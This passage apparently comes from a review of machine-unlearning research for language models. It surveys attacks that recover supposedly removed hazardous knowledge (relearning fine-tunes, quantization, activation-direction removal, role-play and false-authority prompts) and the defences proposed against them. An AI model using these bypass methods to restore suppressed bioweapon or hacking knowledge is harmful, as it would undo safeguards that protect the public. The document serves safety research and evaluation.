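They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts. The first contained the years of major events in the twentieth century. The second came from MMLU, the general knowledge exam, with its subjects grouped into ten categories that share little information. The third was WMDP without the questions that test skills or reuse the same facts. For the fourth, they invented names and birth years and fine-tuned the model on them, since knowing some random birth years can't help anyone guess the others.

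Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, RMU scrambles the activations, and the third method trains the model on wrong answers. They used plain sentences for the unlearning but multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, so a method couldn't succeed just by making the model bad at one format. They focused on unlearned models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain domain.

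The attack showed the model 628 questions six times each, far less data than the 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used. On the three sets of facts the model learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method.

Stronger unlearning didn't stop the attack from recovering knowledge. In one series of tests, RMU was applied to the historical dates so strongly that the model's accuracy on the retain domain fell to 25%, no better than guessing. After the attack, the model still did well on the held-out dates. The attack also recovered most of the accuracy that Zephyr-7B had lost in the RMU version released by Li and colleagues.

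These results explain why Li and colleagues found almost nothing when they trained linear probes on the unlearned model's activations in the first RMU experiments. A probe can only detect what the model computes for a given question. If RMU stops the model from looking up a fact, the fact never reaches the activations, even though it remains in the weights. The probe results are therefore weaker evidence of removal than they first appeared.

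The results for the birthdays were different. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. This is close to 31.2%, the best score Deeb and Roger got when they ran the attack on a control model that had never learned the birthdays. After RMU, the recovery rate was still high.

That control also shows how much the procedure inflates the attacker's score, which is the best result across six learning rates, with the model checked after each of six passes. With 157 test questions, luck alone moves a guesser's score by about 3.5 points either way, so the best of many attempts can easily be around six points above the 25% expected from guessing. This bias is too small to explain the high recovery on pretrained facts, but it could account for some of the difference between methods.

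Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays were easier to remove because fine-tuning changes a model only superficially. If so, an unlearning method that passes a test on recently added facts may still fail on knowledge from pretraining, the kind a developer would want to remove. But they had only one set of facts added by fine-tuning, and they left the question open.

They also checked that the attack could find knowledge they knew was there. They taught the birthdays to only the first half of the model's layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the dates had to still be in the first half. The model's accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while it kept 82% on others. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%.

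### Smaller attacks and a rounding trick

Much smaller attacks can also work. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models that had gone through RMU on just ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities. Those examples couldn't have taught the models the hazardous material, which suggests that RMU had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. The team got a similar result without fine-tuning by removing particular directions from the model's activations.

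Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, trained unlearned models on text only loosely related to the unlearned material. After training on public medical articles, one model produced harmful knowledge about biological weapons. After training on general encyclopaedia text about the Harry Potter books, another reproduced passages of the novels word for word. The second result is easier to interpret because an encyclopaedia article doesn't contain the wording of the novels, whereas the medical articles might have taught the model some relevant science.

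In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) then tested eight unlearning methods under the same conditions against eleven attacks, five that changed only the model's input and six that tampered with the model itself. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning undid the best methods. The success of tampering attacks also predicted how well new prompt attacks would do, and usually overestimated it. A developer who never intends to release the weights can therefore still fine-tune its own unlearned model to get a cautious estimate of what users might extract with prompts.

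Some unlearned models recover the knowledge they were meant to forget without any further training. People who run open-weight models on small computers often compress them by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. At full precision, the unlearned models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression to four bits per weight, they retained 83% of it.

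Compressing a model by rounding its weights can undo unlearning because these methods change each weight only slightly, to protect the rest of the model. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten text, so any knowledge it restores must still have been in the model. Larger changes would avoid the problem but would do more damage to the abilities the developer wants to keep.

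A user who compresses an unlearned model to fit it on a laptop could bring the knowledge back by accident, and harmless fine-tuning can do the same.

### How the knowledge is hidden

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in publicly available models before and after unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. A neuron here is a small unit that responds to certain inputs by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge.

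*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that researchers tested 23 unlearned models with two versions of the exam. The usual version asks for a letter from A to D, and some of the models scored close to 25% on it, which is what random guessing would give. The other version removes the letters and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each answer. On this version, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

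Some of those correct rankings may be lucky, because the questions a model gets right beforehand include some that even one that had never studied cybersecurity could guess from the options. But guessing is unlikely to explain all the correct rankings, given what happened when the researchers changed the models' internals.

Researchers found that unlearning methods hide answers in two ways. Several methods, including gradient ascent (training the model to do worse on the forget set), suppress the answer near the model's output. The model still seems to work out the answer in its middle layers, but then a group of neurons that fire on all text, amplified to between 3 and 50 times their normal strength, suppresses it. Other methods make cybersecurity text disrupt everything the model computes after reading it. Shone and Dunlap compare this mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a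 particular input triggers. According to 新智元, the methods that looked best on the ordinary exam work this way.

Unlearning with two of the methods, including CUT, the predecessor of RMU, shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in a single common direction. Removing only that shift raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In a few of the models, resetting dozens of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

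Resetting neurons isn't a practical attack, because it requires a copy of the model from before the unlearning, and anyone with that copy could just use it. But it is strong evidence that unlearning hid the knowledge rather than removed it, because a few dozen neurons could hardly store the answers to a long exam on hacking, though they could easily block access to them.

This also explains why unlearning can look effective and still be fragile. A method that trains a model to recognise a subject can lower its scores on the whole subject without changing how it stores individual facts, but an attacker then only has to disable that one mechanism to recover them.

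### Recovering facts with prompts

All of these attacks need access to the model's weights. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether someone who can only send prompts could recover unlearned facts. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, and then used four methods to unlearn two of the invented authors. One method was RMU, and the other three train the model directly against giving the correct answer.

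The standard measure for this benchmark compares the unlearned model's behaviour with that of a model trained only on the authors to be remembered, and the best score is 1. Three of the methods looked excellent on this measure, scoring between 0.919 and 0.999, while RMU scored 0.765.

A second language model then wrote prompts to extract the 40 forgotten answers and rewrote the prompts that failed. It used eight styles of prompt, such as role-play, false claims of authority and text for the model to complete. A third model scored each reply for leakage from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The average success rate was 72.8% to 75.3% for the three methods that train against the reply, 84.3% for RMU and 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

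*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a post on Microsoft's website, presents its study as evidence that information can look forgotten without being hard to recover. That is right, but the percentages probably overstate how much was recovered. When one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, the judge was right about seven. It had counted two wrong answers as leaks, including one that described a florist as an architect, and missed one real leak.

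The RMU figure looks especially doubtful. Three of the ten replies came from the RMU model, and the human found no clear leak in any of them. Two described the invented novelist as an author of programming manuals, and the third was a vague reply to a question that already contained most of the answer. Ten hand-picked examples can't correct a rate based on 320 attempts per method, but they are a reason not to treat 84.3% as the share of facts that RMU failed to remove.

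Some of the answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example, a prompt got a model to say that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but a model that had never heard of him might well say the same. Attacking a model that had learned only the other 198 authors would show how much guessing contributes. However, easy guesses should have leaked from all the methods, and the leakage scores for the same questions correlated only weakly between methods, at most 0.29.

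Translating the questions into seven other languages recovered much less. Of 1,116 replies, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks, although Gupta and colleagues used a different measure for the translated questions and warn against comparing the two rates directly.

These facts came from fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found easier to unlearn than pretrained knowledge, so it is notable that prompts worked at all, at least on the replies that the human confirmed. But a 3-billion-parameter model with 40 forgotten answers is very different from a large commercial model with most of virology suppressed. The result also doesn't apply to every method, since circuit breaking held up about as well as filtering against the prompt attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

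Shankar and colleagues criticise the standard benchmarks on similar grounds. TOFU and WMDP use a fixed set of questions, while a real attacker who knows the unlearning method can keep adapting until an attack works. The researchers know of no standard test that uses adaptive attacks with access to the weights, or that reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting.

### Detecting suppressed knowledge without an attack

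Attacks are expensive, and a failed attack proves little. It would be useful to measure what a model still knows by looking at its activations. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose comparing each question with an anonymous version of itself. "Where did Harry Potter go to school?" might become a question about where some unnamed boy went to school. Subtracting one set of activations from the other,

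$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i),$$

where $h(q_i)$ is the average activation vector for question $i$ and $h(a_i)$ the one for its anonymous version, cancels most of what comes from grammar and phrasing. What remains should be the contribution of the name.

The researchers expected these differences to point in similar directions across many questions if the model knows the subject, because they all lead to the same body of knowledge, and to scatter if it doesn't. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the differences clustered for Harry Potter questions and scattered for questions about the invented TOFU authors. On a measure of scatter that runs from 0 to 2, the average gap was about 1.2. The researchers chose the layer at which each measure best separated the two sets of questions, so the gap would be smaller without that choice.

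Next, they applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare) and attacked the results. Attacks that put examples in the prompt tended to recover less knowledge from models with more scatter. The rank correlation was moderate, about −0.51 across some 45 runs, which means roughly a quarter of the variation in one ranking is associated with the other. For other attacks, different measures predicted recovery better, and the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. A developer could use this to decide which unlearned models to test first, but not to declare one safe.

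The comparison is also a little unfair, because Harry Potter and the TOFU authors differ in more than whether the model knows facts about them. Harry Potter is one of the most famous names on the internet, while the TOFU authors were invented for a benchmark. Peleg and colleagues explain that the ideal reference would be a model pretrained without the subject, but that this is too expensive to build. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come close to that ideal for hazardous biology. Running the same measurements on them would show whether an unlearned model's activations resemble those of a model that never learned the subject or only those of a confused model.

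### Knowledge that was meant to stay

Fast recovery may not always prove that an unlearned model's knowledge was only hidden. Developers want the model to keep neighbouring subjects, and those can help it work out or relearn what it lost. If someone could remove exactly the facts about Harry Potter, the model would still know about British boarding schools, wizards in general and many other novels. It might then work out much more from a little Harry Potter text than a model that knew none of this would.

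*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found in experiments on encyclopaedic data that related knowledge can let a model infer a fact that seems erased. Even related facts that the model holds with low confidence weaken the unlearning considerably. To address this problem, a later paper, *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, proposes removing supporting facts along with the target, using the Weasley family as an example.

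Deeb and Roger's design guards against the attack set teaching the test set, but it doesn't entirely rule out the model inferring test answers from related facts it still knows. For example, a model that has lost the year of the first Moon landing may still know who was president and which war was going on. With a little practice at answering questions about historical dates, it might work out the year from these facts. The random birthdays have no such connections, and they are also the one set on which two of the three methods seemed to succeed. That result fits Deeb and Roger's explanation that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove, but it fits inference from related facts just as well.

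The experiment by Rosati and colleagues, who trained the Deep Ignorance models on some WMDP-Bio questions and tested them on others, gives an idea of how large the effect can be. By Deeb and Roger's formula, which divides its score on the held-out questions by the unfiltered model's, the filtered model has a recovery rate of

$$\frac{45.3}{60.0} \approx 76\%,$$

although it had barely any of that knowledge to recover. Exam technique and ordinary biology presumably supplied the rest. Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions, and their model probably knew more to start with, so the equivalent figure for their WMDP test should be lower. Still, 88% has to be read against what an ignorant model would get on the same exam, which may be far above the 25% for guessing.

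The evidence that unlearning hides knowledge is therefore strongest where related knowledge can't explain the recovery. Rounding the weights gives the model no new information or practice, and training on ten unrelated examples gives it very little. The clearest comparison comes from O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning on harmless data. Their filtered models had the same ordinary biology to reason from but didn't recover, so the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken model was not something a model could infer from related subjects.

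Whether the model hid an answer or pieced it together makes no difference to an attacker, but it matters a good deal to a developer choosing between unlearning and a new pretraining run. Hidden knowledge is a weakness of unlearning that filtering doesn't share. A model that rebuilds facts from neighbouring subjects would still do so after filtering, unless the developer removed more of those subjects from the training data.

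Tests can also make hidden knowledge look as if it has been removed. Deeb and Roger warn that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. A method that makes fine-tuning difficult could have the same effect. They tried their attack on one such method, and it succeeded only after they searched widely for the right training settings. A developer who ran the attack once, with ordinary settings, might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

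There is no comparable test for skills yet. The method needs a list of independent facts, and the ability to find flaws in software isn't one. Training a model on half of a programming course will help it with the other half whether or not it had been trained on the course before. Deeb and Roger say their approach doesn't cover such abilities, so a developer who used unlearning to remove a model's hacking skills would have no equally clean way to check whether the model still had them.

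## Can unlearning be made to survive further training?

Hidden knowledge is less of a problem if an attacker needs a long time to uncover it. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues set the standard, because 10,000 steps of fine-tuning didn't fully undo the filtering, while dozens of steps undo ordinary unlearning. Since 2024, several groups have tried to match that durability by designing unlearning methods to resist fine-tuning. They often report good results, but most of the attacks used in the tests are small, and the developers usually tested their own methods.

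### Training against simulated attacks

The most direct approach is to attack the model while training it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first applied an ordinary unlearning method, which didn't need to resist anything. Then they ran two nested loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the model goes through 64 steps of fine-tuning, as if an attacker had downloaded it. In the outer loop, the training program checks how well the attacked copy handles hazardous text, and adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack will achieve less next time. The outer loop ran for 750 steps, with the objective

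$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if that model still handles hazardous text badly, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ rises as the model loses other abilities.

An exact solution would have to trace every original weight's influence through all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical for a model of this size. TAR instead treats the change the attack makes to the weights as fixed, so it can compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

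The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Maximizing the attacker's loss only made it spike in the first few steps of the attack and then quickly fall. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success maximizing entropy, which is highest when the model assigns the same probability to every possible next token. With that target, the simulated attacks eventually failed over their whole length.

For the final test, they ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology version and 24 on each of the others, most for 500 steps. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column covers the MMLU subjects unrelated to the one removed.

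| WMDP subject | No safeguard | RMU, before → after attack | TAR, before → after attack | Other knowledge, no safeguard → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The attacks nearly undid RMU but had little effect on TAR. An average over many attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is, though, because an attacker needs only one that works. The 35.2% for biology would also result if 21 attacks left accuracy at 28.1% and the other five brought it back to 65%. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR held up unevenly against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks. They also added some of the test attacks because these had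 broken earlier versions of the method, so the final version was partly adapted to the tests used to evaluate it.

TAR also lowered the model's scores on unrelated knowledge by 10.6 points on average, while RMU lowered them by less than two. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models stayed within about two points of the unfiltered one on general benchmarks. A version of TAR meant to keep models refusing harmful requests did less well. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its conversation score was 6.3 out of 10, down from the ordinary model's 8.1.

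Qi and colleagues re-examined such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Casper and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that methods designed to resist tampering also fail early when other people attack them, and that the outcome is sensitive to the attacker's settings. They also cite it as evidence that techniques that do withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to do major damage to general knowledge and fluency. The entropy target may partly explain TAR's losses. A model trained on data that never mentioned a virus will still write grammatical sentences about it, whereas TAR trains the model to make all next words about equally likely.

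Qi and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers had tested some of these defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) confirms that a widely used collection of harmful examples has the same material in its safety-training, attack and test sets. A defence can then look durable because the model has already trained on the attacker's data.

### Looking for a flat region

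TAR simulates whole attacks, which takes a lot of computation. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the simulated attack with a single worst-case nudge to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\ \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, which is low when the model does badly on hazardous text, and $\ell_r$ is the retain loss. The attacker picks the change $\delta$ that most undoes the unlearning, moving the weights by at most a distance $\rho$. The developer looks for weights that leave the model still doing badly on hazardous text after that change.

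For a small $\rho$, the worst nudge simply points uphill, along the gradient of the forget loss. Substituting it back gives

$$\ell_f(\theta + \delta^*) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|$$

so the method amounts to unlearning with a penalty on steepness. This technique, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), existed already as a way to make models generalise better. To see why flatness should help, suppose the forget loss around one unlearned model is $50w^2$, where $w$ is how far fine-tuning has moved a certain weight, and around another it is $0.5w^2$. Moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first model and by 0.005 in the second.

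Fan and colleagues added SAM to negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes the hazardous text less likely than it was in the original model. They worked with Zephyr-7B and relearned from small samples of the forget set. They report "unlearning effectiveness", which is one minus the accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Converted back to accuracy, their results are:

| Attack | NPO (%) | NPO with SAM (%) |
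|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43 | 30 |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61 | 50 |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63 | 55 |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63 | 41 |

SAM helped in every case, and it helped more than each of four other ways of smoothing the loss. It also helped when the attacker fine-tuned on news articles, film reviews or school mathematics, and it protected the model from an automated search for jailbreak prompts. But its advantage shrinks as the sample grows, from 13 points at 20 examples to 8 at 60. Both versions also did a lot of damage, scoring 44% and 42% on MMLU, while Li and colleagues measured 58% for Zephyr-7B before any unlearning.

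The mathematics covers much less ground than an attack does. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.01, a limit on the combined movement of all the weights, because 0.1 got in the way of the unlearning and 0.001 gave little protection. A popular type of optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate in its first step. With seven billion weights and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the combined distance is

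$$10^{-5} \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 0.8,$$

about 80 times $\rho$. An attacker of this kind leaves the protected region at once, and whatever resistance remains beyond it comes from experiment and not from the objective.

Another group, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), has since tested the method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They ran Deeb and Roger's test, which fine-tunes on some of the unlearned facts and checks the rest, on Llama-3.1-8B. After the attack, the model unlearned with NPO scored 66.7% on the held-out biology questions, and adding SAM lowered this only to 61.9%. The original model scored 64.0%. Accuracy in their paper is the average probability that the model gives to the right answer, so these figures aren't comparable with Fan and colleagues'. Flatness alone was therefore not enough to make the unlearning survive a longer attack.

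### Changing only some internal directions

Xiao and colleagues investigated why relearning works so fast. They recorded a model's activations on the forget set and used principal component analysis to rank directions by how much the activations varied along them. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along these directions, and the relearning attack reversed those changes, often by more than 90%. It reversed changes along the many minor directions much less.

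Their theory, which treats the model as approximately linear, predicts how much of the change along direction $k$ an attacker undoes in $T$ steps:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time the attacker has recovered 90% along the first, the formula gives about 2% along the second, and reaching 90% there takes a hundred times as many steps. The proposed reason is that dominant directions carry what the texts have in common, such as their topic. Fine-tuning on any related text restores that. Minor directions carry details peculiar to each text, so different examples pull them different ways.

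Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang had already proposed a method that fits this picture in 2025. Their Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) filters each weight update before applying it. The update to a layer is the product of two vectors, the layer's input activations $a$ and the gradient $g$ at its output. CIR removes the common directions from both:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(P_g\, g)(P_a\, a)^\top$$

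where $P_g$ and $P_a$ are the filters and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Xiao and colleagues' own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), changes the loss instead. It subtracts the average activation direction and the top few components before computing how much the model has forgotten, so the training gets no credit for changes that an attacker could easily reverse.

They combined both with MLP Breaking, a relative of circuit breaking that acts on the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that seem to store facts. The biology results were:

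| Method | MMLU (%) | Held-out questions before attack (%) | After attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 60.3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 64.9 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

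This is the most encouraging result for unlearning so far. The best combination ended close to the 25% chance level after an attack that recovered nearly everything from the plain method. It lowered general knowledge by less than a point, compared with more than ten for TAR. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU made little difference without it. The gain from adding MCU to CIR is hard to judge because the test uses only about 29 of the forget set's 144 biology questions, so the three-point gap between the last row and CIR alone is worth about one question. On cybersecurity, adding SAM to CIR worked better than adding MCU, 28.5% against 31.6%, but that test also had only a few dozen questions.

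Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at their own method. The attacker had the original model and fine-tuned the unlearned one until its activations resembled the original's on the attack facts. This brought plain gradient ascent back to 64.7% on biology, but CIR without MCU only to 31.8% and the combination with MCU only to 28.0%. Nobody with the original model would need such an attack, but it is a harder test than the usual one.

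The main doubt is that the method may have removed only a list of known facts and left the rest of the subject in place. Xiao and colleagues' forget set contained three short sentences related to each question, including the test questions. RMU, by contrast, trained on scientific papers and had to generalise to questions it hadn't seen. The attack also doesn't show how quickly someone with the papers could teach the model the removed facts again, which the attack on the filtered models did measure.

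Xiao and colleagues didn't test jailbreak prompts or rounding the weights either. Rounding is worth testing because CIR and MCU disturb the model so little, and compression tends to erase small changes to the weights.

A related method limits which weights may change at all. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, start from the observation that unlearning often recruits previously inactive weights to suppress an answer, much like the amplified neurons that Shone and Dunlap described. Their method, FDCU, first computes for each weight

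$$A_i = \theta_i \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the hazardous text. A positive value means the weight helps to produce that text. FDCU strongly reduces updates to all the other weights, so the training has to weaken the ones that produce the answer and can't easily build a new block in front of them. A second filter protects the weights that matter for general knowledge.

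In a test on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose only from 30.9% to 31.5% after fine-tuning on a fifth of the forget set. With CIR, a competing method that the same group tested, it rose from 31.4% to 32.3%. But the attack was mild. Even with plain gradient ascent, whose unlearning other tests easily reverse, accuracy rose only from 36.7% to 42.3%.

### Slowing the attacker's optimiser

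Unlearning could also leave the knowledge where it is and make fine-tuning towards it slow. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. The steep directions force the attacker to take small steps, and small steps make little progress along the gentle ones. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest. For a simple bowl-shaped loss and a standard choice of learning rate, the distance to the best solution obeys

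$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2.$$

The formula guarantees a 90% reduction in the squared distance after about 230 steps when $\kappa = 100$, and after about 23,000 steps when $\kappa = 10{,}000$.

But this guarantee covers only the attacker's worst case, and real training may do much better, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. They show that the attacker can still make fast progress if the harmful loss is steep near the released weights. Their method, BECON, therefore raises the condition number and also flattens the harmful loss around those weights. During training, it takes one small step in the direction an attacker would take and penalises any drop in the harmful loss. For a small step, this again penalises the size of the gradient, as in SAM. Most of the protection comes from the flattening. When they fine-tuned a model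 on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, 23.9% of its replies to malicious questions were harmful without either change. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flattening alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

For unlearning, Nguyen and colleagues added BECON to NPO on Zephyr-7B and attacked it with 60 examples from the WMDP-Bio forget set. Unlearning effectiveness was 0.64 with BECON and 0.37 without. Since effectiveness is one minus accuracy, the attacked models answered

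$$1 - 0.64 = 36\% \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - 0.37 = 63\%$$

of the questions correctly. Chance is 25%, so the protected model was 11 points above guessing and the unprotected one 38 points above. Li and colleagues measured 63.7% for the same model before unlearning, so 60 examples undid ordinary NPO almost completely. BECON kept most of the effect. It also did better than SAM, which Fan and colleagues left at 55% after an attack of the same size, though the two groups ran separate experiments.

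The attack was tiny, however. It updated the weights after every four examples, so a single pass over 60 examples makes 15 updates. O'Brien and colleagues made 10,000 updates when they attacked their filtered models. Even if each of the 60 examples had 2,000 tokens, a generous guess, this attack would have used 120,000 tokens, compared with their 305 million. At the same price per token, it would cost about 2 cents and theirs about $50. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after the $50 attack, whereas BECON had lost ten points after the 2-cent one.

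Longer attacks on a different task suggest what would happen next. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmful examples alone. They compared BECON with TAR and RepNoise, an earlier defence that makes the activations on harmful text look like noise. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies after different numbers of passes over the data.

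| Passes | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON held for ten passes but then failed, and by a hundred passes the three differed little. Nguyen and colleagues say their method slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it". These results concern refusals, not knowledge, so they are only a rough guide to unlearning. TAR's poor results also depend on how competing researchers set it up.

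The table shows a single run of each method, which can mislead. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-pass attack on RepNoise with different random seeds, they got 15.7%, 44.4% and 36.9%. The first result alone might have made the defence look successful.

BECON can also make useful fine-tuning harder, which matters because people download open-weight models partly to adapt them. The protected model learned to classify film reviews as well as the unprotected one and news articles slightly better, but after both were trained on school mathematics, it solved 16.0% of the problems and the unprotected model solved 18.2%. Even before fine-tuning, the protection lowered the model's scores on two reasoning benchmarks by about four points each.

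Relying on slow learning is also fragile because an attacker can rewrite a model's weights so that it gives the same answers but learns faster, as Rosati and colleagues showed. Nguyen and colleagues accept that defences based on curvature alone have this limit, and say that their plateau is a response to it. The attacks they report vary the learning rate, the number of passes and the share of weights trained. An attacker who rewrote the weights first would be a harder test of the defence.

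### Developers' tests and outside tests

Casper and colleagues write that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. They say the best methods last only "around several hundred steps" when other researchers attack them. They report that filtered models last thousands of steps.

Some of the gap may come from measuring attacks in different units. An attack of 500 steps with 32 examples each uses 16,000 examples, so the same defence could be described as surviving "several hundred steps" or "tens of thousands of examples". But units don't explain why methods fail when an outsider changes the learning rate or the kind of fine-tuning. Developers tend to test against the kinds of attack they designed the method to resist, and have little reason to spend weeks looking for one that breaks it.

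| Method | Attack in the developers' own test | Test by another group |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Mostly 500 steps | Qi and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues, on refusals only, where it failed early |
| SAM | 20 to 60 examples, up to three passes | Xiao and colleagues: little help with NPO, mixed results with CIR |
| CIR | | Two rival groups used it for comparison, and it held up |
| MCU | 100 passes over four-fifths of the listed facts | None known |
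| FDCU | Fine-tuning on a fifth of the forget set | None known |
| BECON | 60 examples for unlearning, 100 passes for refusals | None known |

The claims for MCU, FDCU and BECON, all from 2026, therefore still depend on their developers' own reports. The evidence for CIR is stronger, because two groups with competing methods both found it hard to undo. But those groups ran the same attack on every method they compared and had no need to adapt it to CIR, so their results are weaker evidence than a real attempt to break it would provide.

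Tests on released models are even rarer. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They point to two new software toolkits for such tests, but neither covers the full range of attacks. The training data, learning rate and optimiser can also change the outcome.

The most useful missing experiment for choosing between a retrofit and a new pretraining run is fairly simple. It would apply CIR to the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained, using papers instead of a list of facts as the forget set, and then subject that model to the same 10,000-step attack as the filtered models.

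## How much of a pretraining run does lasting removal need?

Unlearning with RMU or circuit breaking takes minutes, while filtering requires a whole new pretraining run. A developer who can't afford to start again might still use a tenth or half of the original computation if that made the removal last. Lee and colleagues tested this trade-off by combining unlearning with distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher".

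### Same outputs, different weights

They first checked whether a model that behaves like a filtered one also relearns the removed material as slowly. They pretrained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, which stood in for the hazardous subject, and another of the same design on the English alone. They also trained two 300-million-parameter models on English text and arithmetic, one with all four operations and the other with only addition and subtraction.

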